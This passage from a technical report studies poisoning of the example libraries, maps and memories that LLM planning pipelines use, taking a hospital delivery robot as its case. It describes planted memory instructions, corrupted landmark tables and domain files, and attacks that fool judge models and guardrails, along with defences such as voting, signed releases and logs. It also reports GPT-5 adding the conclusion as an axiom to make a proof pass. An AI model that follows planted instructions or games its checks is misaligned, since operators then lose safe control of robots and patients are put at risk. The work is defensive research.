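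A larger store weakens planted records but does not make them harmless. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,227 cases in which an attacker plants false facts, preferences or instructions through ordinary interactions. With no defence, ten models gave the attacker's answer in 62.55% of cases on average. The researchers then tested Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 with the memory systems Mem0 and MemGPT, holding 50, 200 or 500 records. Increasing the store from 50 to 500 records lowered the attack success rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, to between 38.61% and 44.42%.

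The retrieval method mattered about as much as the size. Those figures for Mem0 come from a hybrid search of word matching and embeddings. With embeddings alone, the rate at 500 records was about 21%, and the models also did better on clean tasks. Srivastava and He suspect that their agent's combined search made planted records easier to retrieve, because a record had to score well on only one of the two measures. But in code-generation tests by Lin and colleagues, word matching retrieved far fewer flawed examples than embeddings did. An operator can't assume that either method is safer and should test both on the hospital's own library.

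These memories can also be harder to check than a library of past translations. A reviewer can compare a stored formula with the request beside it, but the text of a stored claim that a service has moved to a new address may not be enough to verify it. Gao and colleagues planted every harmful record themselves, so their results show how well such records survive but not whether they lead to new ones.

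Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) did track copies in *MemoryDojo*. They added one malicious instruction to one tool result, such as an email, and followed the agent through later sessions with no further action by the attacker. The benchmark has 155 such runs and five memory systems. It separates sessions that retrieved only the original planted record from those that retrieved a later entry containing the same instruction. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 runs in which all tasks were of one kind, such as banking.

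| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved the instruction | Share of those with a later copy | Later tasks in which the agent followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 40% | 21% |
| Memora | 86% | 38% | 20% |
| Letta | 65% | 23% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 22% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 18% | 8% |

When a language model refined the instruction for each memory system, the share with a later copy rose to between 37% and 63%. The agent then followed the instruction in 9% to 46% of later tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching records make an instruction look like an established requirement. Two or three wrong pairs in one prompt could have the same effect. Uptake would then rise as copies accumulated, and the hospital table would understate the growth.

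Existing clean records had the opposite effect. In longer runs that mixed all four kinds of task, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The agent then followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But with Memora it still did so at least once in 45% of runs.

The copies in these tests came from the agent's later work or from memory systems that rewrite their own entries. An example library normally stores pairs unchanged, so only the translator's output can spread an error. The translator also can't follow a formula as a command, as it can a malicious instruction. The percentages therefore don't predict what would happen in the hospital, but they show that everyday use can produce copies of a single record.

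### Rules for admitting a translation

None of these experiments tested human approval, re-translation, quarantine or limits per contributor, so the comparison below rests mostly on how each rule works.

| Rule | Wrong pairs it can stop | Wrong pairs it lets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Those the reviewer recognizes | Plausible readings that the reviewer shares | A few minutes per pair |
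| Independent re-translation | Errors copied from saved examples | Errors that both translations contain | Rejects new local conventions |
| Quarantine before reuse | Errors that someone reports during the wait | Errors nobody notices | Good examples arrive later |
| Limit per contributor | Many pairs from one account | One wrong pair, and copies saved from other people's requests | Busy wards reach the limit |
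| Record of what the robot did | False claims that a translation ran or succeeded | A wrong formula that the robot followed exactly | Upkeep of a protected log |

Human approval is the strongest rule for a library of this size. Reviewing 40 pairs a month at five minutes each takes just over three hours. The reviewer should see the full exchange and use the checks already described for worked examples. The person who submitted the request shouldn't approve the pair.

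Re-translation can reduce that work. A second translator translates the request again, and a program tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. The second translator's prompt contains only permanent checked pairs, because if it included saved pairs, existing copies of an error would help to admit new ones. If the second translation agrees with 80% of correct formulas and 5% of wrong ones, m falls from 2 to 0.125.

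However, agreement picks out the least useful examples, since the second translator managed without them. The disagreements include the errors, but also the local conventions that the library most needs. It makes sense to discard most of the pairs on which the translators agree and send the disagreements to a reviewer.

Quarantining a wrong pair for a month only delays its effect if nobody finds the error, because the pair then leaves as many copies as it would have without the wait. The operator should use that month to run the removal test on the pair, since an error such as a route through the ward on the way back may never cause a complaint. Waiting also lets a reviewer look at a month's pairs together and notice that one account has submitted only temporary bans.

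A limit on records per contributor would have weakened the attack by Zhang and colleagues. In the paraphrase test with Trace2Skill, the attack succeeded 23.5% of the time with five records, 73.5% with ten and 95.71% with 15. But the limit does little against copying, because each copy comes from an innocent nurse's request. To catch copies, the pipeline has to log which examples were in the prompt when the translator wrote each formula. The hospital can then refuse to save a translation unless every example in its prompt had already passed review. An unreviewed wrong pair could still cause wrong goals, but it could not leave copies. The log would also let someone find a bad pair's descendants during recovery.

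An automatic check for contradictions could help the reviewer. Gao and colleagues tested a check that compares each new record with trusted records already in memory. It lowered the attacker's success rate from 45.37% to 4.77% when one record was plainly harmful, but only from 76.72% to 27.80% when the record stayed harmless until a particular situation arose. Accuracy on clean tasks barely changed, but this is weak evidence that the check does no harm, because it let the clean background records through without examining them. A library could use a similar check to flag a new pair whose request closely matches a trusted one but whose formula is not equivalent. The check would miss a set of correct but one-sided pairs.

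The last rule concerns claims about the past. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026, preprint) addresses attacks in which an agent's memory falsely records that a safety step is complete. Its defence keeps a separate log that only trusted code can write to, and the agent may skip the step only if the log shows that it was completed. No attack succeeded in tests with three models and three kinds of task. Srivastava and He propose signing the records of an agent's successes, but don't test this. Signing is no substitute for the log, because a translator that signed each translation it saved would sign its own wrong formulas too.

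For the hospital, a protected log could record each request, formula, plan and actual route. The pipeline could then refuse to save a translation if it never ran, or if the request banned a room and the robot entered it. But when the robot goes to the lab and stays there, the log looks the same for a permanent ban and a temporary one. Rahman and Kim name two limits that also apply here. Their log protects only the decisions that someone has connected to it, and an old entry remains valid after the facts have changed. A translation that was right last year may be wrong once the hospital changes what "avoid" means, so saved pairs need an expiry date or a fresh review.

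An operator can measure m before turning on automatic saving. The operator adds a known wrong pair to an isolated copy of the pipeline, replays a month of logged requests with the proposed admission rule, and counts the saved formulas that repeat the error. Two more rounds show whether the count is rising. A separate replay without the wrong pair shows how many of those errors the translator makes anyway.

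## Testing the finished goal before the planner runs

The translator passes the goal to the planner before the robot moves, so a check at that point can still stop a wrong goal. The check helps only if it does not rely on the corrupted input. A validator that tests plans against the altered domain file accepts them because it relies on that file.

The rule is easy to break by accident. Every check compares the goal with something else, such as a list of valid names, a description of the building or another model's interpretation of the request. If that also comes from the poisoned file, both sides contain the same error and the goal passes. Some corruptions leave the goal correct and change only what the planner does with it, so even a perfect, independent check of the goal can't detect them.

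### The checks, from cheapest to most expensive

Grammar-restricted decoding, which blocks invalid symbols as the translator writes, adds almost no overhead. It can also restrict the translator to a list of names. Taking that list from a saved copy of the original domain file blocks `dispatched`, the predicate that an attacker added to draw delivery requests away from `delivered`, whereas a list from the working file would allow it.

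A satisfiability check rejects contradictory goals and takes almost as little computation. Running it on the negation as well catches goals that require nothing of the robot, because if no sequence of events makes ¬φ true, then φ holds whatever the robot does. A weakened ban passes both tests, because some routes satisfy it and others violate it.

A solvability check adds little work, because the pipeline has to run the planner anyway. Repairing failures adds more. The loop by Jiang and colleagues, for example, sends the planner's error messages back to the model for up to five rounds. Their June 2026 tests on NL-PDDL-Bench, a benchmark of 13 planning domains, measured the effect of this loop separately from that of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of well-formed files that the planner could solve.

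| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with planner feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 9.7 | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.4 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5 | 29.7 | 37.6 |

Fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the first two rows. With GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuning did harm, and feedback made up for it only in how often the planner could solve the files. The final version's files were solvable about as often as the original model's, but they shared fewer facts with the reference files (an overlap of 31.5%, down from 39.9%). The plans agreed with the reference plans about equally often, so the lost facts may not have mattered much here, but the planner could not detect that they were missing.

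Restating the goal in words lets the person who made the request confirm it. This takes a nurse a few seconds, but a nurse who has to confirm dozens of goals a day may stop reading them. A fixed template is safer than a language model here because it has no examples for anyone to poison. It would turn F lab ∧ G ¬isolation into "The robot will reach the lab and will never enter the isolation ward," and ¬isolation U lab into "The robot will reach the lab and will stay out of the isolation ward until then." A model asked to summarize the second formula might write "Go to the lab, avoiding the isolation ward," which leaves unclear whether the robot may enter the ward after reaching the lab.

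A second language model can check whether the goal matches the request, though this requires another model call and adds some delay. This model should not have access to the example library, because a bad example could lead it to accept the wrong formula as the local convention.

The last check translates the request again without the shared context and tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. The extra translation takes little compute, but someone has to review the disagreements. Many will be false alarms, since even the best small translator in the LTLGuard tests got only 68.5% of formulas right from a plain prompt. If the hospital applies the check only to its 200 monthly requests to visit one place and avoid another, an error rate of about 30% would still produce about 60 disagreements a month.

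### Which corruptions each check can catch

The table applies these checks to five of the hospital's corrupted inputs. It assumes that the checks look up names and rules in the working files, as most people would build them, but that the restatement and the judge don't use the example library. The fresh translation in the last column uses no examples and keeps placeholders for places. For PDDL, it reads a saved list of the original predicates because it could not write a goal without predicates.

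| Corruption, and the goal it produces | Grammar | Satisfiability | Solvability | Restatement in words | Second model as judge | Fresh translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered "avoid" example: ¬isolation U lab | Misses | Misses | Misses | May catch | May catch | Catches, if it is right |
| Description "isolation ward" moved to the storeroom: F lab ∧ G ¬storeroom | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
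| Added predicate: `(dispatched samples)` | Misses | Not applicable | Misses | May catch | May catch | Catches, if it is right |
| `drop` no longer requires `robot-at`: `(delivered samples lab)` | Misses | Not applicable | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| `move` no longer requires `permitted`: `(delivered samples lab)` | Misses | Not applicable | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

A restatement misses the swapped ward even though the formula contains the word `storeroom`. The template looks up a readable name for that key in the landmark table, where the storeroom's entry is now labelled "isolation ward". The nurse reads that the robot will never enter the isolation ward, which is what she asked for. The judge looks up the same entry and reaches the same conclusion. Taking the names from the door signs instead would avoid this.

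The fresh translation misses the swapped ward because the error enters after translation, when the matcher fills in the places. Both translations correctly produce F atom_1 ∧ G ¬atom_2. To catch the error, the fresh translation needs its own matcher and its own list of places.

For `dispatched`, the template might print "The samples have been dispatched," which sounds reasonable but omits the lab. If the template also uses the predicate's comment, the sentence becomes even more convincing.

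The last two rows contain only misses because the goal is correct. Removing a precondition makes more goals solvable, so the solvability check is less likely to fail. Running the check with the original domain file would not help either, because `(delivered samples lab)` has a valid plan under the original rules, through the corridor and the hall. The check would pass, and the planner would then use the altered file to find a different plan. The hospital has to test that plan against a trusted copy of the rules.

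The restatement in the last row is also misleading. It includes the samples being in the lab but omits the ward. The ward is omitted even when the domain file is clean, because the ban was never part of the goal. A nurse who objected would be told every time that the ward is closed anyway, and would eventually stop objecting.

### How well a model can judge a translation

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models write unfaithful translations to make a proof succeed. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to turn the premises into axioms, write the conclusion as a theorem, and prove or disprove it in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms match the English premises.

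When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the results, and Kim and colleagues found no sign of systematic gaming. A model that couldn't find a proof usually reported failure. Claude Opus 4.5, used as a judge, classified the translations behind 95 of 124 wrong answers as faithful. When the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, the unfaithful share of these errors rose from 12 in 75 to 17 in 49, though these numbers are small.

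The errors changed when the researchers had the model write the axioms and theorem in one stage and prove the theorem in a second, without changing what it had written. GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of 909 attempts, and in most of those it added the conclusion as an axiom. A program could detect this by comparing the text from the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms. When it went wrong, it had usually mistranslated a premise in the first stage, so the two stages agreed and comparing them would not reveal the error.

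One premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. There was no premise that these were the same event. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences as a statement about the last Olympics, which made the proof trivial, and the judge model did not detect the error. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge did not detect that either.

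Poisoned examples produce errors of this second kind. The formula is wrong from the start and consistent with everything that follows, so comparing later stages with earlier ones won't reveal the error. A model judge is the natural tool for catching it, but these misses suggest that the judge is weakest when a wrong translation reads naturally. The paper doesn't give a detection rate for the judge, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many bad formulas would get through.

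A check by a second model has had some success against a different attack, in which the backdoor is in an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model to specialize it. In an April 2026 experiment, the check cut attack success to 20%, with a delay of 8 to 9 seconds. A backdoor in the translator's weights doesn't affect a judge with clean weights, but a poisoned table can mislead both models if they both read it.

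### Defences that isolate retrieved text

A bad example can influence the whole output when it shares a prompt with good ones. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers questions from documents that a search step has found, has a similar problem. To address it, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so a bad passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. It then merges the answers.

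Merging is difficult because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent ones. The other combines the models' probabilities for each next word. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far one corrupted group can shift the result.

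These limits make it possible to prove, for particular questions, that the answer will stay correct whatever the attacker writes. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could give this proof for 38% of the questions. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and allowed no such proof. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used models such as GPT-3.5 and mostly assumed one bad passage among ten. The defence also needs useful passages to outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person could not tell which answer to believe.

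Two methods from 2026 avoid the cost of generating several answers. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form every group of n texts from the K retrieved ones and compute an embedding for each group. They then look for the smallest region of the embedding space that contains more than half of the groups, and give the model a weighted average of the texts at its centre. This requires clean groups to be in the majority:

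C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

Here ε is the number of poisoned texts and C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts from K. With ten texts, two of them poisoned, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean, so pairs satisfy the condition. Groups of three don't, because only 56 of the 120 are clean. On the MS MARCO question set, with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, PRA-RAG answered 71% of the questions correctly and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

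Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far poisoned texts can move the averaged embedding, but they don't prove that the answer is right. They say the method doesn't need clean and poisoned texts to be clearly separated in the embedding space, but a later step in their argument assumes that they are.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters the documents before the main model reads them. A separate, freely available model reads the question alone and then with each document in turn, and the program records how each document changes that model's internal state. The program subtracts the change common to all the documents, then removes the documents that are far from the majority. At most about half of the documents remain, and the main model needs only one call.

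The proof for RAGSentinel assumes that fewer than half of the documents are poisoned, that unpoisoned documents cause similar changes, and that poisoned ones cause clearly different changes. Quan and colleagues report low attack success on three question sets and accuracy comparable to that of ordinary RAG. Their strongest attackers knew how the defence worked but had no access to the separate model.

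Neither method carries over well to an example library. Documents about the highest mountain should all give the same answer, but five correct examples can have five different formulas. A method that removes outliers could therefore delete the only example of a permanent ban, just as CLD-KB, the category-based filter, could. An average of formulas is also meaningless, because the average embedding of F atom_1 ∧ G ¬atom_2 and ¬atom_2 U atom_1 doesn't correspond to any requirement a planner could follow.

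### Voting by logical equivalence

A program can determine exactly whether two formulas mean the same thing, which is an advantage over ordinary answers. This suggests adapting RobustRAG for translation pipelines, but none of the results above measure how well that would work.

The pipeline retrieves five examples as usual but translates the request five times, with one example in each prompt. A program then groups equivalent formulas, which requires at most ten comparisons. If a group has at least three formulas, the planner receives one of them. Otherwise, the system asks the user. The table shows the nurse's request with one corrupted "avoid" example and then with three, assuming that the translator always copies the corruption.

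| Example in the prompt | Formula with one corrupted | Formula with three corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| First | F lab ∧ G ¬isolation | F lab ∧ G ¬isolation |
| Second | G ¬isolation ∧ F lab | G ¬isolation ∧ F lab |
| Third | F lab ∧ ¬F isolation | ¬isolation U lab |
| Fourth | F lab ∧ G ¬isolation | ¬isolation U lab |
| Fifth | ¬isolation U lab | ¬isolation U lab |
| Result | Permanent ban wins, 4 to 1 | Temporary ban wins, 3 to 2 |

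When one example is corrupted, the correct formula appears in three different forms. The equivalence check counts these as the same formula, while a vote on the text would count them separately. The formula that isn't equivalent to the others also shows which library entry needs review.

With three corrupted examples, the wrong formula wins the vote. No voting rule can fix this from the formulas alone, because nothing in them shows which three are wrong. The hospital can still treat a 3 to 2 split as a warning and ask the nurse whenever a request contains a ban.

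The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each translation sees only one example. Suppose each clean translation is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent. Without an attack, at least three of the five translations are right for 94% of requests. If one example is corrupted, at least three of the other four must be right, which happens for 82% of requests. If each clean translation is right only 60% of the time, these figures fall to 68% and 48%. In practice the errors won't be independent, because the same model makes all five translations and may misread an ambiguous word the same way each time.

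Accuracy would probably drop most on complex requests. "Go to the pharmacy, then the lab, and stay out of the isolation ward" contains an ordering and a ban, and the library may illustrate them in separate pairs. A local convention that appears in only one pair would also be outvoted. Putting two examples in each prompt, as RobustRAG's groups allow, is a reasonable compromise. Ten examples would give five votes, and one bad example would affect only one of them.

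For bans, the pipeline could combine the five formulas instead of voting, so that the planner has to satisfy all of them. Its plan then satisfies the correct formula if at least one translation is right. In the hospital's case, F lab ∧ G ¬isolation implies ¬isolation U lab, so combining them gives the correct formula even if four of the five examples are corrupted. However, one mistaken or malicious example can block a request or add a pointless stop, so it makes sense to combine only the bans and vote on the rest of the formula.

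Neither method helps with the landmark table or the domain file, because the pipeline has only one of each. Both also miss a library whose examples are all correct but one-sided, since every translation may then have the same bias.

*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest published evidence on voting, though it did not test attacks. For each logic problem, a model drafts several plans in words and turns each one into a program for a solver. The system discards programs whose constraints allow no answer or several answers, then takes a vote among the rest. On law-school admission questions, GPT-4 got 36.4% right with one attempt and 78.4% with 20. Without the discarding step, it got 45.1% right with 20 attempts.

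Voting therefore did little until the system removed bad programs. The system could identify many of them because every exam question has exactly one right answer, a fact that doesn't depend on the translation. A nurse's request comes with no similar fact, so the hospital shouldn't expect the same gain. All 20 attempts also used the same worked examples, so a poisoned example would have been in every prompt. Ni and colleagues voted on the answers and name grouping programs by logical equivalence as future work.

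### RoboGuard with a corrupted map

A different approach is to check the plan against safety rules that don't come from the request. RoboGuard, the guardrail presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, uses rules that a designer writes in advance, such as "do not harm others" and "stay away from hazardous areas". While the robot works, a protected language model takes these rules and the robot's current map, which lists regions, objects and the connections between them, and writes LTL constraints for that place. If region_5 is hazardous, the constraint would be G ¬goto(region_5). The protected model never receives the user's request, so a hostile request can't influence it directly.

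A conventional program then turns the robot's proposed plan into a sequence of actions and checks it against the constraints. If the plan satisfies them, the robot can go ahead. Otherwise the program rejects the plan and keeps only the safety constraints. The paper proves that the result satisfies the constraints whatever the original plan was.

The main tests used seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three simulated environments. An automated method for writing hostile prompts made the unprotected robot accept 92.3% of the harmful tasks, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. All ten harmless tasks still worked. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's constraints and the robot's map, the rate rose to 5.2%. On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful tasks. RoboGuard's failures came from missing constraints, for example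 when the model didn't recognize that a hammer could be a weapon. In one set of environments, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack's success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

These attackers could read the map but not change it. The paper acknowledges that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures. For example, the hospital has the rule "stay out of the isolation ward." Suppose region_5 is really the ward and region_8 is the storeroom. The table is derived from the published design, not from an experiment.

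| What the map says | Constraint RoboGuard would write | Plan that enters the real ward |
|---|---|---|
| Region_5 is the isolation ward | G ¬goto(region_5) | Rejected |
| Region_8 is the isolation ward and region_5 the storeroom | G ¬goto(region_8) | Accepted |
| Region_5 has no label, and no region is an isolation ward | None | Accepted |

The proof still holds in all three rows, because it shows only that the plan satisfies the constraints the model wrote. One of the paper's demonstrations shows the same dependence without an attack. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint against hitting anyone until the robot had detected a person with its cameras and added them to the map.

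The remedy is to give RoboGuard a map from a different source than the landmark table. RoboGuard would then catch both the altered "avoid" example and the missing `permitted` if the plan returned through the ward. It would still accept plans that use `dispatched` or the altered `drop`, because leaving the samples in the pharmacy doesn't violate a safety rule. It would also reject legitimate deliveries to the ward unless the rule made an exception for them.

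The command `goto` also needs attention because, in the published interface, it finds its own route to the destination. A plan containing only `goto(lab)` never calls `goto(region_5)`, so it appears to satisfy the constraint even if the shortest route to the lab runs through the ward. The hospital's own `move` action avoids this gap because it covers one doorway at a time. For a command like `goto`, the check should cover every room on the route.

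### Judging a plan step by step

Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, use a language model as a judge to look for harm without a list of rules. The system removes objects irrelevant to the plan, then gives the judge one action at a time, along with the actions so far and the current state of the surroundings. If the judge accepts the action, another model call predicts the new state. This is meant to catch harm that builds up over several steps, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying the glass into a coffee machine.

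The researchers tested PROTEA on household plans, some with harmful actions inserted, and compared it with a judge that read the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
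| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

For these three models, judging step by step caused more false alarms and caught no more harm. The judges objected to actions that looked suspicious in isolation, such as walking towards a bin. Three other models improved. Phi-4 and Mixtral-8x22B caught only about half of the harmful plans when they read them whole, but substantially more with PROTEA. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the model. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital than in this dataset, because nearly all of a hospital's plans are harmless.

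Unlike RoboGuard, PROTEA doesn't need a designer to anticipate each danger, but it has the same weakness with a corrupted map because it takes the state of the surroundings as given. Its judge also doesn't receive the user's request. It could flag a plan that pours detergent into a coffee machine, but it would have no basis for flagging one in which the robot loads the blood samples and stops. To catch that, the hospital would have to give the judge the nurse's words along with the plan. The judge could then detect that the robot never goes to the lab, or that `drop samples lab` happens while the robot is still in the pharmacy. A check of the goal alone would miss these two errors or catch them only sometimes.

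## Managing changes to shared files and recovering from a bad one

One successful check on the edit that introduces a poisoned library pair keeps the pair out. Once the pair is in the library, a check on finished goals has to catch every goal it damages, and there could be hundreds. Some bad edits will still get through, so the hospital also needs records that let it find and undo their effects.

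### From a proposed edit to a live file

In the hospital's inventory, ward coordinators could change the example library through a correction form whose entries nobody reviewed, and a nightly import could change the site facts. It is safer if people and imports can only propose changes. Each proposal goes into a separate copy of the files. A release program then moves approved changes into the live files, which the translator and planner can read but not change.

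A second person should approve each change after seeing both the changed text and what the change does. For the altered "avoid" pair, a text comparison would show one short formula replacing another. The release program could also show the return trip through the isolation ward, which only the new formula allows. For a changed landmark, it could draw the old and new regions on the floor plan.

Nobody can review several hundred imported facts every night. The program can let routine changes through and hold for review those that loosen a restriction, such as a new `permitted` fact for a restricted room. The same distinction helps in an emergency. One nurse should be able to close a ward at night, but reopening it should take two people.

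Approved files then need pinning, which means the pipeline keeps using one exact version of each file until someone approves the next. A cryptographic hash is a safer way to identify that version than a version number, which someone could leave unchanged after editing the file. The hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and changing a single symbol produces a different code. The hospital's release list would hold a hash for the prompt template, example library, landmark table, domain file and site facts, along with the exact versions of the translator and embedding model. The pipeline would not load any file that doesn't match its listed hash. The drawback is that corrections from the supplier also wait for approval, so someone has to review them promptly.

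### What a signature proves

A supplier can sign a release with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the formulas are right or that the supplier still controls the key. The table compares signatures with pinned hashes.

| What happened | Signature valid? | Matches the pinned hash? |
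|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the example library after its release | No | No |
| A thief with the supplier's key publishes a bad update | Yes | No, until the hospital approves the update |
| Someone reinstalls last year's library, which has an error the supplier has since fixed | Yes | No |
| The supplier signs a library with the altered "avoid" pair, and the hospital approves it | Yes | Yes |

Only a check of the content can catch the error in the last row.

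### A regression set that runs on every change

A regression set is a list of requests with known correct specifications. The release program runs every request through the whole pipeline before any change goes live, because adding one pair to the library can push another out of the prompt. Each request needs an expected route as well as an expected formula, since some changes to the domain file alter the route but leave every goal correct.

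The average score is a poor basis for approval because it can rise even when an update breaks some requests. Suppose the hospital has 200 test requests and the current release gets 190 right, or 95%. An update adds some good pairs, which fix six of the ten failures, but it also contains the altered "avoid" pair, which turns four permanent bans into temporary ones. The score still rises to 192, or 96%. The release program should therefore list every request whose formula changed in meaning, and someone should explain each change before approving the release. As in the removal test, the program should run each request several times, and someone should look into any request that drops from ten right answers in ten runs to four.

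Someone who can edit both the library and the expected answers can make a bad change pass, so different people should control them. The expected answers also need updating when the hospital changes its rules, and those updates need the same two-person review.

### Evidence from public markets for agent skills

Nobody seems to have counted the errors in example libraries or domain files that are in use. The closest comparison with measurements is the public market for agent skills, which are saved instructions, sometimes packaged with scripts.

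Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 42,447 skills from two markets in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates and unusable entries. Their scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of these. They estimate that the true figure is between 23% and 30%, partly because the scanner's language model gave inconsistent results. On 200 skills labelled by experts, 86.7% of those the scanner flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones.

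Liu and colleagues count careless code and risky habits as vulnerabilities too, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of skills are attacks. About a fifth of the flagged skills, or 5.2% of the total, had patterns that they considered strong signs of malice. In a smaller sample of 1,218 skills, the most common pattern was an unpinned dependency, where the skill installs whatever version of another package is current. A reviewer can approve such a skill and still get malicious code later if someone publishes a bad version of that package.

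Popular skills still need review. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,500 skills from another market in *SkillProbe*, and more than 90% of the most popular ones failed. That rate is much higher than 26.1%, probably because their audit was stricter and blocked any skill that even one of its initial checks flagged.

Approval and removal also work badly in these markets. According to Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a user's approval applies to a skill's identity, not to a particular version, so an edited skill keeps its earlier approval. They also describe a July 2026 campaign, which security researchers at Zenity Labs reported, that reached more than 1.7 million installations. The hosting platforms removed the malicious entries within twelve hours of learning about them, but copies remained in other repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listings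 and on users' machines. The skill format provides no way to send a withdrawal notice to installed copies. Deleting a skill may not end the damage either, because the skill may already have written instructions into other files that the agent reads at startup.

A domain file or example library is much less powerful than a skill. An agent may follow a skill's instructions with its user's permissions, which can include running programs, reading passwords and sending data over the network. A planner only uses the rules in a domain file to search for plans, and a stored formula can't run code, so the audit's two most common vulnerabilities, data theft and excessive privileges, have no direct counterpart in these files. Equivalence checks also make a formula easier to verify than a page of instructions. The 26.1% figure does not estimate how many library pairs are wrong.

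The problems with updates and copies do carry over. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, describes many skill libraries as "authored once, versioned rarely". A hospital that treats its example library this way won't know which version produced a particular goal.

### What to log with each specification

The record for each request should let someone reconstruct the translation months later. The entries below are illustrative.

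| What to record | Example for the nurse's request | Use during recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Release and file hashes | Release 41 | Shows which versions the pipeline read |
| Retrieved pairs, with versions, ranks and scores | Pair 31, version 4, ranked first at 0.91; three others | Finds every request that a bad pair reached |
| Full prompt and model settings | Complete text, including fixed examples | Allows a repeat of the translation |
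| Landmark matches | "the isolation ward" matched to `isolation` | Separates matching errors from translation errors |
| Lifted and finished formulas | ¬atom_2 U atom_1; ¬isolation U lab | Gives the formula to compare with a new translation |
| Plan and actual route | Returned through the ward | Shows whether a wrong formula had consequences |
| Later uses | Saved as pair 152; not a standing goal | Finds copies and goals still in force |

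The ranks show which pairs only just entered the prompt and might not appear in a repeat. Logging a few pairs that ranked just below the cutoff is also useful, since one of them will replace any pair the hospital deletes.

Someone who poisons a library may also try to edit the log. One protection is to store a hash with each record that covers both that record and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

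Here rᵢ is the record, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. Changing an old record changes its hash and every later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute all those hashes, so the hospital should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators can't change.

### Tracing a wrong answer to a stored text

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a tool that traces wrong answers in question-answering systems back to poisoned documents. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the five documents closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one is written to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the documents that the model flags, retrieves more, and repeats the check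 until the model has classified at least five as harmless.

In tests with three question sets and three attacks, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of documents correctly. It flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless documents and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. A simpler method, asking the answering model to explain which documents it had used, missed 17% to 33% of the poisoned documents in two of the three attacks. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on the translator's explanation of which example it followed.

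RAGForensics also tests for ordinary mistakes. It removes the suspect documents and reruns the question. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack did not cause it.

The same group later found attacks that defeat RAGForensics. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report that RAGForensics missed 79% of the poisoned documents on one question set and 87% on another under an attack called Phantom. Phantom makes the system refuse to answer, and the instructions in its documents also misled the model judging those documents.

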